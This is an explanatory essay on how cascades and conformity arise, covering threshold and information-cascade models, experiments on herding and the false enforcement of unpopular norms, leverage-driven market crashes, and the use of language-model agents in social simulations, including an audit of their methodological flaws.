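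Slee also questions the assumption that protest becomes safer as it grows. Tiananmen Square did not become safer as more people gathered there, and some protesters set out to provoke a response. People may join a large protest because it matters more, or because a divided country forces them to take sides. In Kuran's theory, citizens hide their opposition until a cascade begins. Slee objects that before an uprising these citizens look exactly like contented ones, and that hidden opposition explains little if observers can identify it only after a revolt.

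Granovetter's framework can accommodate part of this criticism. A threshold sums up everything that affects a person's willingness to act, including loyalty to a group and a sense of what is right, so a protester whose identity is at stake has a lower one. But the model takes thresholds as given. It does not cover what a crowd wants or how movements change thresholds, though movements spend much of their effort trying to do so. Earlier political sociologists, by contrast, concentrated on explaining a movement's aims by the experiences of the groups its members came from, according to Walder (2009). Still, Slee (2013) concedes in *Notes on Identity, Institutions, and Uprisings* that no rival theory explains the suddenness of these uprisings as well as the cascade models do.

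Organisation also affects how easily a cascade breaks down. In Granovetter's crowd with nobody at threshold 1, two people have a threshold of 2. If they could talk beforehand, they could agree to join the instigator together. Each would then have two others rioting, which meets their threshold. With three people rioting, the person with threshold 3 would join, and eventually so would everybody else. In *Structure and Strategy in Collective Action*, Chwe models people who tell one another their thresholds through a social network, and concludes that the classic bandwagon models overstate fragility. Close-knit groups matter in Chwe's model because their members know one another's thresholds and know that this knowledge is shared.

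## How people who learn from each other's choices settle on the wrong one

Threshold models don't explain why anyone would wait for others to act. One possible reason is that the others may know something. A diner who sees a full restaurant next to an empty one has some evidence about the food, and it is sensible to use it. Two papers from 1992 showed that when everyone does this, the whole population can end up with the worse option.

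*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) describes 100 people who choose in turn between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Everyone knows the odds are 51 to 49 that A is better. Each person also has a private signal, which is evidence that may be wrong. All the signals are equally reliable. Suppose 99 signals favour B, but the person whose signal favours A chooses first and goes to A. The second person's signal favours B, but they can infer from the first person's choice that the first signal favoured A. The two signals cancel out, leaving the odds at 51 to 49, so the second person also goes to A.

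The third person learns nothing from this, because the second person would have gone to A with either signal. The third person is therefore in the same position as the second and also goes to A, as does everyone after them. All 100 people eat at A, although their signals together make it practically certain that B is better. If the second person had gone to B, the third would have had two signals for B against one for A, and everyone else would have gone to B. Banerjee calls this effect on later choosers the herd externality.

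### When it becomes rational to ignore one's own signal

The other paper, *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992), works out how often this happens in a simple case. People decide in turn whether to adopt something, such as a new crop, that is equally likely to be worth adopting or not. Each person sees what everyone before them chose, but not the signals those people received. Nobody gains anything by matching the others. People who find the evidence evenly balanced toss a coin.

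Suppose that each signal is right 60 per cent of the time and that the crop is in fact worth adopting. The first person follows their own signal. The second does the same if their signal agrees with the first person's choice, and otherwise tosses a coin. The first two choices can then turn out in three ways:

- Both people adopt with probability 0.48. Either both signals are right (0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36), or the first is right, the second is wrong and the coin favours adopting (0.6 × 0.4 × ½ = 0.12).
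- Both reject with probability 0.28. Either both signals are wrong (0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16), or only the first is wrong and the coin favours rejecting (0.4 × 0.6 × ½ = 0.12).
- They choose differently with probability 0.24.

Now suppose that both have adopted and the third person's signal is unfavourable. The probability of two adoptions is 0.48 if the crop is good and 0.28 if it is bad, so the odds that it is good are 12 to 7. An unfavourable signal is one and a half times as likely if the crop is bad, which reduces the odds to 8 to 7. The crop still has a 53 per cent chance of being good, so the third person adopts whatever their signal is.

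The fourth person knows this, so they learn nothing from the third person's choice. They face the same odds of 12 to 7, and so does everyone after them. This is an information cascade, in which people rationally ignore their own evidence and copy those who chose before them.

If the first two people choose differently, their signals must have differed, so the third person is in the same position as the first. Each new pair therefore starts a correct cascade with probability 0.48, a wrong one with probability 0.28 and none with probability 0.24. After ten people, fewer than one population in a thousand is still without a cascade. About 63 per cent of populations, or 0.48/(0.48 + 0.28), end up in the correct cascade, and the other 37 per cent end up in the wrong one.

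The order of the signals can determine the outcome. If the first two signals are favourable and the next two unfavourable, everyone adopts, but if the same four signals arrive in the reverse order, everyone rejects.

### How little the group learns

In this example, someone who chooses alone is right 60 per cent of the time, and someone with a million predecessors is right 63 per cent of the time. The gain is small because people's choices do not fully reveal their signals. If people could see one another's signals, the majority of the first 100 signals would be right about 98 per cent of the time.

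More reliable signals help, as the same formula shows. In this table, the possible gain is the difference between choosing alone and always being right:

| How often a signal is right | Populations that end up wrong | Share of the possible gain that people get from watching others |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 43% | 4% |
| 60% | 37% | 8% |
| 70% | 25% | 18% |
| 80% | 14% | 29% |
| 90% | 6% | 40% |

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a survey of the field, show that this share always stays below half.

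Everyone in the model wants the same thing, so a wrong cascade is bad by their own standards. Banerjee points out that before people know their place in the queue, they might all agree to stop the first few from seeing anyone else's choice. If the first 21 people in the example chose without looking, each would be right 60 per cent of the time, which is hardly worse than when they could see earlier choices. But the choice made by most of them would be right about 83 per cent of the time, and everyone after them could do at least that well by copying it.

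Some courts have used a similar safeguard. According to the Talmud, the judges of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority so that the junior judges could not simply follow the senior ones. In the model, if the first person's signal is slightly more reliable than everyone else's, the second person defers to it at once, and the whole population acts on that one signal. This suggests that a respected first voter can do harm even with such a small advantage in judgement.

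Cascades also depend on people having only a few options. If farmers chose how much land to plant with the new crop, each farmer's signal would change the amount slightly, and later farmers could infer the signal from it. People in Banerjee's full model still herd despite choosing from a continuous range, because only the exact right choice earns anything. Transplant patients face a yes-or-no choice, and the survey cites evidence that they turn down good kidneys because patients ahead of them in the queue did so.

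### Why a little public information can overturn a cascade

A cascade does not grow stronger as more people join it. After a million adoptions the odds are still 12 to 7 in the crop's favour, because only the first two choices carried any information. If a public report as reliable as one person's signal then comes out against the crop, the odds fall to 8 to 7. The next person adopts if their own signal is favourable, but rejects if it is unfavourable, since that moves the odds to 16 to 21. People's choices reveal their signals again, and a new cascade can form in either direction. In this example, even a report that is right only 54 per cent of the time would break the cascade.

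The mere suspicion that circumstances have changed can break a cascade. In one example from Bikhchandani and colleagues, there is a 5 per cent chance that the better option has changed after 100 people have chosen. The next person goes back to relying on their own signal, and the population switches more than 9 per cent of the time. Bikhchandani and colleagues think this fragility explains why some customs collapse suddenly. Conformity that rests on punishing deviants, by contrast, tends to become harder to break as more people conform.

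Repeated public reports make the correct outcome much more likely. When private signals are right 75 per cent of the time, a population of 1,000 ends up in the correct cascade 81 per cent of the time without any reports, and 98 per cent of the time with an average of ten. But a weak report released before anyone has chosen can make the correct outcome less likely. If it is only slightly more reliable than a private signal, everyone follows it, and the population in the 60 per cent example is then right about 60 per cent of the time instead of 63.

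Real cases are harder to interpret. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a village in New Mexico where the share of growers planting a hybrid corn rose from nothing in 1945 to 60 per cent in 1947, then fell to 3 per cent in 1949. The corn yielded three times as much as the old variety, but the villagers decided it tasted worse. This may have been a wrong cascade that broke, but the growers had also eaten the corn, whereas people in the model never find out how earlier choices turned out.

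### Laboratory tests

In a laboratory, experimenters know everyone's signals and can check whether people ignore them. The economists Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt published the first well-known test in 1997. Six people took turns guessing which of two equally likely states was true, using private signals that were right two-thirds of the time. Cascades formed, and in 64 per cent of the 45 sequences one lasted to the end. But participants whose signal contradicted a cascade went against it more than a quarter of the time.

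Sequences of six are too short to show what happens after a cascade forms. Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues (2007) found in *Self-Correcting Information Cascades* that cascades in longer sequences kept collapsing and forming again. Their participants, mostly students at two Californian universities, saw on a computer an urn of nine balls, mainly blue or mainly red. Each person privately drew one ball, and then they took turns guessing the urn's main colour, with every guess visible to all. A correct guess paid a dollar and a wrong one ten cents. The first cascade lasted to the end in only 25 of 322 sequences of 20 or 40 people.

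The breaks helped the group because 84 per cent of the people who broke a cascade had drawn a ball that contradicted it, so those who came next could treat a break as evidence against the cascade. After a wrong cascade broke, the next one was correct more than 21 per cent of the time, whereas a correct cascade that broke was followed by a wrong one less than 6 per cent of the time.

Goeree and colleagues explain this with a model in which people make mistakes, but less often when they have more to lose. Someone whose signal contradicts a cascade loses less, on average, by going against it, and so does it more often. Every choice therefore reveals a little about the person's signal, and beliefs eventually converge on the truth. Mistakes had a similar benefit in Macy and Evtushenko's crowds, where they let participation spread despite gaps in the thresholds.

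How long a cascade lasts depends on how accurate the signals are. Cascades kept breaking when signals were right five-ninths or two-thirds of the time. In one extra session, where signals were right three-quarters of the time, 28 of 30 sequences of 20 people kept a single unbroken cascade. More accurate signals make a wrong cascade less likely to start, but these results suggest that it may last longer if it does.

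Participants may break cascades because they give their own signals too much weight. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, combined data from 13 experiments and estimated how often a person's signal was wrong in each situation. People should abandon their signal once it is more likely wrong than right, but the average participant did so only when the odds against it were more than two to one.

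In *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, a comment on Weizsäcker's paper, Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) confirmed the bias but found it smaller. Weizsäcker had estimated the reliability of the signals from the data, although the experimenters had told participants the true figures. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues applied the true figures to 30,683 decisions and found that people went against their own signal once the probability that doing so was right reached about 61 per cent, or odds of roughly 1.6 to one. When following others was the better choice, participants did so 60 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent in Weizsäcker's analysis, and they earned 87 per cent of what the best choices would have paid. In a separate experiment with almost 20,000 decisions, the same economists found hardly any bias.

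Even a small bias of this kind can be good for the group. In the example with signals that are right 60 per cent of the time, the share of populations that end up wrong falls from 37 to 31 per cent if people with evenly balanced evidence always follow their own signal instead of tossing a coin. It falls to 23 per cent if people also keep following their own signal until one option is three choices ahead, and everybody knows they do this. Some people then choose the less likely option, but their choices give better information to everyone who chooses after them.

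Other people make the opposite error. In *An Experiment on Social Mislearning* (Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker, 2015), participants had to estimate the sum of their own signal and all the earlier ones. The previous person's estimate should already include the earlier signals, so participants should simply add their own signal to it. Three-quarters did this. The others neglected the overlap between earlier estimates and imitated too much, though their losses were mild.

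### The music market

Unlike laboratory sequences, songs have no right answer that the experimenter knows. To find out whether a hit owes its success to the song or to early luck, a researcher would have to release the same songs several times, starting over each time. Salganik, Dodds and Watts did this with a website where people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download any they liked. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006) reports two of these experiments, with 14,341 participants in all, most of whom came from a website for teenagers.

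The site randomly assigned participants to two conditions. In the independent condition, they saw only the names of the bands and songs. In the other, they also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. The site divided this second group among eight separate "worlds", each with its own download counts starting at zero. The worlds had the same songs and similar people, so any lasting differences between them had to come from chance and from what people saw others doing. The experiment measured a song's quality by its share of downloads in the independent condition.

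In both experiments, downloads were spread more unequally across songs in all eight worlds than in the independent group. Success was also harder to predict, since a song's share of downloads differed more between two worlds than between two random halves of the independent group. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

Both effects were stronger in the second experiment. The first showed the songs in a randomly ordered grid with download counts beside them, while the second listed them in a single column with the most downloaded at the top. Salganik and colleagues treat this as a stronger social signal, but songs at the top of a list are also easier to find, so some of the increase may be due to position rather than what people inferred from the counts.

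Salganik and colleagues describe the result as similar to an information cascade but not identical. Participants could listen to songs before deciding, and could download several or none. Their tastes also differed, so participants in a world where a mediocre song became popular had not made a mistake, as a group that guessed the wrong urn had. Still, the experiment shows that popularity can be a poor guide to what people would have chosen independently.

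*Leading the Herd Astray* describes a later experiment that tested whether false popularity could become real. The researchers inverted the true popularity of songs in a music market, so that the least popular appeared to be the most popular. Among 12,207 participants, most songs became popular or unpopular in line with the false counts. But the inversion did not sustain itself across the market as a whole. The advantage from early luck may also fade if people keep choosing for long enough, as it did in van de Rijt's experiment.

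## Unpopular norms and forced selling

In an information cascade, people follow others because the others may be right. But people also go along with practices they privately dislike, and some of them scold anyone who doesn't. In Hans Christian Andersen's story *The Emperor's New Clothes*, swindlers sell an emperor a robe they say is invisible to fools. Everyone pretends to admire it for fear of looking foolish, until a child laughs.

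Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when most members of a group privately reject a norm but wrongly assume that the others accept it. Students, for instance, tend to be less comfortable with heavy drinking than they believe other students to be. Pluralistic ignorance is fragile, because one person who breaks the norm and goes unpunished shows everyone else that they had nothing to fear. Centola, Willer and Macy (2005), in *The Emperor's Dilemma*, set out to explain norms that would survive open dissent. They proposed that people who privately doubt a norm may punish those who break it, because someone who conforms only to be accepted worries that others can tell, and criticising a dissenter is an easy way to look sincere.

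### A rule for doubters

The model has 1,000 agents on a grid, each with eight neighbours. A few are true believers, who always comply with the norm. The rest are disbelievers, who oppose it with a conviction *S* that ranges from just above 0 to 0.38. At the start, all agents act on their own beliefs and none pressures any other.

The pressure on an agent is the share of its neighbours who are pushing it to comply, minus the share pushing it to deviate. A disbeliever then follows two rules:

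- comply if pressure > *S*
- also push others to comply if pressure > *S* + *K*

*K* is the cost of enforcing the norm, which Centola and colleagues set at 0.125, or one neighbour in eight. These rules give the following results for a disbeliever picked at random:

| Neighbours enforcing the norm (out of 8, none opposing) | Chance of complying | Chance of enforcing too |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 0% |
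| 2 | 66% | 33% |
| 3 | 99% | 66% |
| 4 | 100% | 99% |

True believers, by contrast, enforce the norm because they want others to follow it. They do so whenever more than one in eight of their neighbours is deviating. As the norm spreads, believers therefore enforce it less, while doubters come under more pressure to enforce it.

### How three believers can start a cascade

Suppose three believers occupy adjacent squares in a column, surrounded by disbelievers. Each believer has at least six deviating neighbours, so all three begin to enforce the norm.

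The disbelievers immediately to the left and right of the middle believer neighbour all three believers. With three of their eight neighbours pressuring them, they will almost certainly comply, and each has a two-in-three chance of enforcing the norm as well. If both enforce it, the four disbelievers beside the top and bottom believers also have three enforcing neighbours, two believers and one disbeliever. If those four enforce it too, the nine agents form a solid block. Anyone facing the middle of one of its sides now has three enforcing neighbours, so the block can keep growing.

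The believers inside the block now see only compliance, so they stop enforcing the norm. Even if they left, the doubters would keep it going. Everyone remaining would then prefer the norm to disappear, which makes it a collective harm by their own preferences, but anyone who broke it alone would face enforcement from the others.

Whether the cascade starts depends on where the believers are. When Centola and colleagues scattered five believers at random among 995 disbelievers, no cascade started, because a disbeliever with one enforcing neighbour never enforces. When they put the believers together, a cascade was almost unavoidable. Adding an equal number of disbelievers with unshakeable convictions did not prevent it.

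A small group of believers cannot spread their norm if everyone can see everyone else. Five enforcers among 1,000 people exert a pressure of 0.005, far too little to make anybody join them. Believers need to make up about a third of the population to succeed. Beyond that point, additional believers weaken enforcement. If 90 per cent of the population believes in the norm, each believer sees only 10 per cent deviating, too few to make enforcement worthwhile, so believers leave the dissenters alone.

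### Why distant ties and sincere converts stop it

Centola and colleagues then replaced some of the ties between neighbours with ties to random agents elsewhere on the grid. Replacing fewer than 1 per cent had little effect. Above that level, cascades became smaller and rarer, and above 10 per cent they did not occur.

Random ties can stop an unpopular norm from spreading, although they usually help things spread. In Watts's model, a cascade travels through agents who respond to a single active contact, so one long tie can carry it to a new area. In the unpopular-norm model, one contact is never enough to make a doubter enforce, and the norm spreads because nearby agents have neighbours in common. Two agents two squares apart in a row share three neighbours, so when everyone around one of them is enforcing, three of the other's neighbours are enforcers. If random ties reduce the overlap to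 one neighbour, the second agent may comply but will not enforce, and the norm goes no further.

Centola and colleagues interpret this as a sampling problem, in which doubters mistake local pressure for general support and distant ties correct the mistake. But the model's agents hold no opinion about general support and react only to pressure. The interpretation also conflicts with the field evidence they cite. In a 2003 study of five vegetarian housing cooperatives, James Kitts found that local ties gave members a more accurate picture of how far others supported the rules, because people admit to close friends that they break them, which the model's agents never do.

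Another version let doubters come to believe in the norm after enforcing it for a long time, which destroyed the norm rather than strengthening it. In a typical run, everyone except the original believers was enforcing by step 80. The doubters with the weakest convictions converted first. They no longer had doubts to hide and did not care enough to enforce the norm for its own sake, so they stopped enforcing. This reduced the pressure on the remaining doubters. Compliance collapsed around step 560, and by step 600 two-thirds of the population refused to comply.

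### Experiments on false enforcement

Outside a laboratory, it is hard to tell people who believe in a norm from those who only pretend to. In *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms*, Willer, Kuwabara and Macy (2009) therefore created norms that participants had good reason to doubt.

In the first experiment, 52 students tasted three cups of non-alcoholic wine. Two cups held the same wine, and the third held that wine with vinegar added. Before rating the wines, each student saw the ratings of four other tasters, who were really computer simulations. All four praised one of the identical wines and rated the other far lower, on average below the wine with vinegar. A fifth simulated taster, who rated after the student, dissented by rating the two identical wines equally. About half of the students followed the majority and rated the praised wine above the identical one.

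The students then graded one another's skill as tasters. Those who had followed the majority graded the dissenter below the other tasters when everyone could see the grades, but above them when the grades were secret.

In the second experiment, the experimenters gave 76 students a deliberately meaningless passage by the physicist Alan Sokal and attributed it to a Harvard professor. On a scale where an A counts as 4, students gave the passage an average of 1.56 in private and 2.73 after seeing four others praise it. As in the first experiment, those who had joined in the praise favoured fellow conformists over the dissenter only when their grades were public.

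The third experiment tested whether enforcement makes people look sincere. Forty-five students read about someone who had praised the same passage in a group, and guessed the opinion that person had given of it in a confidential questionnaire. Their guesses were more favourable if the person had also given a critic of the passage a low grade, at 7.73 out of 10 compared with 6.31. Kim and Zuckerman Sivan point out in *Faking It Is Hard to Do* that, if this holds generally, a group will have people who enforce its norms as long as it has insecure members.

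These results support the rule for doubters, within limits. Participants gave up nothing by enforcing the norm, whereas agents in the model do. Enforcement also seems to require some uncertainty. In a pilot with 18 people, participants disagreed when the simulated tasters praised the wine with vinegar in it. Willer and colleagues inferred private opinions from secret grades and did not establish that people criticised the dissenter in order to look sincere. They also did not test the model's main claim, that enforcement spreads from one person to the next.

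Real norms can also collapse as the one in the fable does. Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin (2017), in *From Extreme to Mainstream*, found in experiments that Donald Trump's rise in popularity and election victory made people more willing to express xenophobic views in public. Many people would want to keep the norm that weakened, so private opposition to a norm does not show that the norm is harmful.

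### When a price fall forces funds to sell

In financial markets, a contract can make people act against their own judgement even if they have nothing to hide. Investment funds often borrow to buy more of an asset than their own money could buy. A fund's leverage is the ratio of its assets to its own money. The asset serves as security for the loan, and the lender sets a maximum leverage. If the price falls and the fund exceeds the maximum, the lender makes a margin call, which requires the fund to repay part of the loan at once.

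Suppose a fund has $20 of its own and borrows $80 to buy assets worth $100, which puts it exactly at a maximum leverage of 5. The price then falls by 5 per cent. The assets are worth $95, but the debt is still $80, so the fund's own money has shrunk to $15. With $15 it may hold only 5 × $15 = $75 of assets, so it must sell $20 worth and use the proceeds to repay debt. If this sale, together with similar sales by other funds, lowers the price by another 2 per cent, the fund has to sell again:

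| | Assets | Debt | Own money | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $100 | $80 | $20 | 5.0 |
| Price falls 5% | $95 | $80 | $15 | 6.3 |
| Fund sells $20 | $75 | $60 | $15 | 5.0 |
| Price falls 2% more | $73.50 | $60 | $13.50 | 5.4 |
| Fund sells $6 | $67.50 | $54 | $13.50 | 5.0 |

A fund at its maximum leverage *λ* must sell *λ* − 1 dollars of assets for every dollar it loses, which is four dollars here. (It could instead put in $4 of new cash after the first fall, if it had any.) A fund without debt never has to sell for this reason. In the example, the price has fallen by about 7 per cent, but the fund has lost almost a third of its own money and sold more than a quarter of its holdings. The lender's rule is prudent because it keeps the loan well below the value of the assets behind it. But each sale lowers the price and pushes other funds towards their own limits, which is the externality.

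Thurner, Farmer and Geanakoplos (2012), in *Leverage causes fat tails and clustered volatility*, built this rule into a market with a single asset whose true worth is always $1. One group of traders buys and sells almost at random. The others are ten funds that buy only when the asset is cheap. A fund with wealth *W* wants to hold assets worth

*β* × (1 − price) × *W*, up to a maximum of *λ* × *W*

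where *β* is the fund's aggressiveness, from 5 for the most cautious fund to 50 for the boldest. At a price of 90 cents, the boldest fund wants to hold five times its wealth. Investors move their money to funds that have done well recently.

### Calm markets and large crashes

Funds that do not borrow make the market slightly calmer, because they buy when the price falls. When Thurner and colleagues let the funds borrow to hold assets worth up to ten times their own money, most price changes became smaller still, but large falls became much more common. The chance of a fall larger than *R* was roughly proportional to *R*^(−2.5), so a fall twice as large was about one-sixth as likely. Without borrowing, price changes follow a bell curve, in which the chance of a large fall drops far more quickly as its size increases.

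Crashes followed a cycle. In quiet times, the boldest funds earned the most and attracted new money, so both their size and the market's average leverage grew. Their buying kept the price steady, but the risk of a crash was highest during this calm. Eventually the random traders sold a little, usually no more than normal, while a large fund was at its leverage limit, and the forced sales began. After the crash, with many funds gone, nobody steadied the price, and its fluctuations were nearly twice as large as before.

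A cautious manager cannot easily keep leverage low when competitors use more. When nine funds in the model had a maximum leverage of 3 and the tenth had a higher maximum, the tenth earned better returns and came to dominate the market. Thurner and colleagues conclude that regulating leverage would benefit everyone by preventing "behavior that all are driven to yet no one desires".

A follow-up paper, *Leverage-induced systemic risk under Basle II and other credit risk policies* (Poledna, Thurner and colleagues, 2013), compared how different groups fared in a version of the model where funds could also bet on falling prices. Investors in the funds did best when maximum leverage was fixed at a low level, while fund managers, who collect fees, did best when it was high. High leverage therefore harms investors and lenders, but it is not a collective harm in the strict sense that everyone would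 prefer the same alternative.

### Why tightening credit can make a crash worse

Lenders often reduce the maximum leverage when prices have been swinging widely and raise it when prices have been steady. This is sensible for a bank with one borrower. If the bank in the worked example cut its maximum from 5 to 4 just after the first price fall, the fund could hold only 4 × $15 = $60 of assets and would have to sell $35 worth instead of $20. Even with no price fall, the same cut would force it to sell $20 worth.

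When every lender follows this policy, all the funds near their limits have to sell at the same time. Thurner and colleagues compared a fixed maximum with one that fell as recent price swings grew. The variable maximum was never higher than the fixed one, yet it caused more defaults when the fixed maximum was between 7 and 15. When the fixed maximum was lower, the two policies caused about the same number of defaults.

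Poledna and colleagues tested a version based on Basel II, a set of international rules for banks. It reduced defaults when the maximum leverage was low, but increased them when the maximum was above about 11. The same happened when banks made funds insure their loans fully, because insurance became more expensive just as prices began to swing. None of the groups in the model did best under the Basel rules, but banks lost less under them than under the fixed maximum, where their losses were largest.

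The damage comes from making funds sell into a falling market, and a different contract could avoid that while still letting lenders set limits. If a bank took over a fund's assets and held them instead of demanding repayment, the spiral would not start. Thurner and colleagues note that something like this happened when two hedge funds run by the investment bank Bear Stearns failed. The lender tried to sell the assets, found almost no buyers and kept them.

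### Fear of exposure and a rule about debt

A doubter who criticises a dissenter and a fund that sells at a low price are both protecting themselves, and both add to the pressure on others like them. The doubter could accept disapproval instead, but the fund is bound by a contract it has already signed. It has to sell even though it would rather buy, and everyone in the market may know that.

The two mechanisms also spread differently. False enforcement spreads between neighbours who share neighbours, and it stops when agents can see more of the population. Forced selling spreads through a price that affects every fund at once, so it can start without a local cluster, and seeing the whole market does not protect a fund that has reached its borrowing limit. An unpopular norm can last indefinitely once everyone enforces it, whereas a crash ends when the indebted funds have sold or failed, although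 the survivors then begin to build up debt again.

The individual rule is much better established for funds than for doubters, because it is written into loan contracts. It is less clear how much of real market behaviour the rule explains. Thurner and colleagues say that the near-collapse of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management in 1998 was a case of exactly this mechanism, but they do not claim that hedge fund borrowing caused the financial crisis that began in 2007. They also point out that large falls in American share prices are about as common as in their model with a maximum leverage of 7.5. This is weak evidence for the mechanism, because models in which traders chase recent price trends also produce large falls.

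Volatility in the follow-up model also behaves like the VIX, an index of expected swings in American share prices, rising suddenly and fading slowly. But the model's quiet periods are far too quiet. Poledna and colleagues attribute this to the assumption that all the funds agree on what the asset is worth.

A more recent model supports only part of the original result. *Herding and Liquidity in Order-Book Markets. III* (2026) simulates individual buy and sell orders and varies how strongly the price is pulled back towards the asset's underlying value. When that pull was weak, more leverage made extreme price changes much more common, as in the earlier model. But whether turbulent days came in clusters depended on how weak the pull was, and hardly at all on leverage.

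## Language models as simulated people

The modellers of segregation, riots and market crashes wrote rules for their agents to follow. A simulation can instead use a large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on text to produce text in reply to a prompt. The modeller describes a person and a situation in words, and the LLM writes what the person does next. Researchers call this simulated person a generative agent. The modeller does not have to decide in advance how many unlike neighbours a resident will accept, or how large a riot must be before a bystander joins it. However, there is no written rule to inspect, so it is harder to explain why the population reaches a particular outcome.

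### How a generative agent works

The best-known design comes from Joon Sung Park and colleagues, who built a simulated town with 25 agents in 2023. Each agent begins with a persona, a short description of its name, job, character and relationships. As the simulation runs, a program keeps a log of what the agent sees, says and does, and this log serves as the agent's memory.

The log soon becomes too long to include in every prompt, so the program retrieves only the entries that matter most at the moment. It gives each entry a score:

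recency + importance + relevance

Recency falls with the time since the program last retrieved the entry. Importance is a rating the LLM gave the entry when the program stored it, low for brushing one's teeth and high for a break-up. Relevance measures how close the entry's meaning is to the current situation.

Periodically, the program has the LLM draw general conclusions from recent entries and adds them to the log, which Park and colleagues call reflection. If an agent has spent several evenings at an easel, for example, the LLM may write that the agent cares about painting. The LLM also writes a plan for the agent's day, divides it into shorter steps and revises it when something unexpected happens. The program then combines the persona, the retrieved memories, the plan and the current scene into a prompt, and the LLM writes an action. The program carries out the action by changing the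 simulated world, for example by marking a toilet as occupied, and other agents respond to the change.

Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026) write in *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* that later simulations, some with more than 10,000 agents, use versions of the same parts. The agents are often sessions of a single LLM that differ only in the text they receive, so a population with 10,000 personas may be much less varied than it looks.

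Park's agents kept daily routines, formed relationships and passed on news. Larooij and Törnberg (2025) report in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* that the test of the agents' realism was how believable crowd workers found their answers to interview questions. A believable answer may still differ from the one a real person would give. In 2024 Park and colleagues tested more directly whether agents answer as real people do, by basing agents on two-hour interviews with about 1,000 people. The agents matched those people's answers to a large social survey about 85 per cent as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. But each agent answered separately, so the study did not show that a population of them would interact as people do.

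### An LLM inside Schelling's model

A cautious way to bring an LLM into an older model is to have it handle one part of the rule and leave the rest unchanged. *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues, 2026) does this with a version of Schelling's checkerboard. About 320 agents live on a 20-by-20 board. Each wants at least 70 per cent of its neighbours to be like itself, and discontented agents move to a random empty square.

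All but one of the agents compare colours in the usual way. For the remaining agent, the program describes each neighbour to an LLM as "Sky is beautiful" or "Fire is beautiful", depending on the neighbour's group. Under its instructions, the LLM belongs to a team that likes only blue, or only red. It judges each neighbour as similar or different by calling one of two functions that add 1 to a counter. The program then uses the counts to work out whether the agent is content and moves it if necessary.

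Blando and colleagues first tried four sizes of the same LLM on simple examples. The smallest always gave the wrong answer when the message was that the sky is beautiful. The next smallest got stuck when it had three neighbours to classify. The two larger ones made no mistakes. In the full simulation, the share of contented agents rose from about 65 per cent to nearly 100 per cent within 60 steps, and using the LLM made no detectable difference. Twenty runs took about 2 seconds without the LLM and 8,917 seconds (almost two and a half hours) with it.

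The experiment was very unlikely to produce a different result. An LLM that counts correctly is following Schelling's rule, and a single agent among 320 can directly change the share of contented agents by only 0.3 percentage points, while the estimates had confidence intervals up to 10 points wide. The result shows that an LLM can count and apply the rule, at great expense, but it does not show how an LLM would choose where to live.

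Other researchers have let LLMs make the choice. In *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (2025), LLM residents move between city blocks of limited capacity, much as in Jensen and colleagues' crowding model. They can also write on a shared message board, and the program deletes the less-liked half of the messages after each round. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 simulation by Cheng and colleagues in which LLM agents segregated even though they behaved much alike. That is weak evidence about people, because Schelling's identical counters segregate too and because an LLM's training text almost certainly includes descriptions of his result.

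### A social network without a recommendation algorithm

Larooij and Törnberg's *Can We Fix Social Media?* (2025) describes a simulated social media platform with no algorithm choosing posts to keep each user engaged. Critics often blame such algorithms for social media's divisions. The platform's LLM agents, each with its own persona, can only post, repost and follow one another.

The platform still developed three familiar problems. Agents mostly followed others like themselves, which produced echo chambers. A small elite received most of the attention. Politically extreme users had disproportionate influence, so the platform gave a distorted picture of what its users thought.

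Larooij and Törnberg then tested six remedies that others had proposed. These included "bridging" algorithms, which favour posts that appeal to both sides of a political divide, and hiding like and repost counts. The improvements were modest, and some remedies made matters worse.

If real users behave like these agents, following congenial people and reposting what provokes a reaction could be enough to divide a platform, just as Schelling's movers divide a city without any law. This division is a harm by an outside standard, since the agents have no stated wish for a less divided platform. The simulation is only a how-possibly explanation of division on real platforms. Unlike Schelling's counters, its agents also depend on an LLM's training text, which is full of partisan arguments on social media and complaints about echo chambers. Larooij and Törnberg themselves warn in their review that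 an LLM may reproduce interactions from its training text instead of generating the process that the modeller wants to study.

### An audit of 576 simulations

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) examines how common this problem and others like it are. The auditors collected 576 studies from 350 papers published between December 2022 and May 2026, all using groups of LLM agents to study social behaviour. They checked each study against six principles, whose initials form the name:

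| Principle | What it requires | Studies that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ in background, values, character or role | 85.4% |
| Interaction | Agents respond to one another, not to figures the researcher supplies | 92.6% |
| Memory | Agents carry information from one round to the next | 83.5% |
| Minimal control | The instructions do not push agents towards the expected result | 46.7% |
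| Unawareness | The LLM cannot tell which experiment it is in | 37.7% |
| Realism | The researchers compare the result with evidence about people, not only with another model | 36.1% |

91.1 per cent of the studies broke at least one principle, and only 14 clearly met all six. The percentages in the table exclude studies that did not report enough to judge. The auditors suspect that many of those would have failed, so they treat the table's percentages as upper limits.

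To test unawareness, the auditors gave six recent LLMs the instructions from each study and asked what the experiment was about. The LLMs answered correctly in 65.2 per cent of cases. They recognised classic games most easily, and none of the bargaining studies passed the unawareness test. Only about one in six studies of conformity and peer influence passed. An LLM that recognises a conformity experiment may produce the textbook result instead of responding to its peers.

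In a pilot review of 39 papers, older LLMs recognised 50.8 per cent of the experiments. The auditors conclude that the problem gets worse as LLMs become more capable, though they are comparing figures from different sets of studies. They suggest using LLMs trained only on historical text. An LLM trained on text up to 1930, for example, could not know about later experiments.

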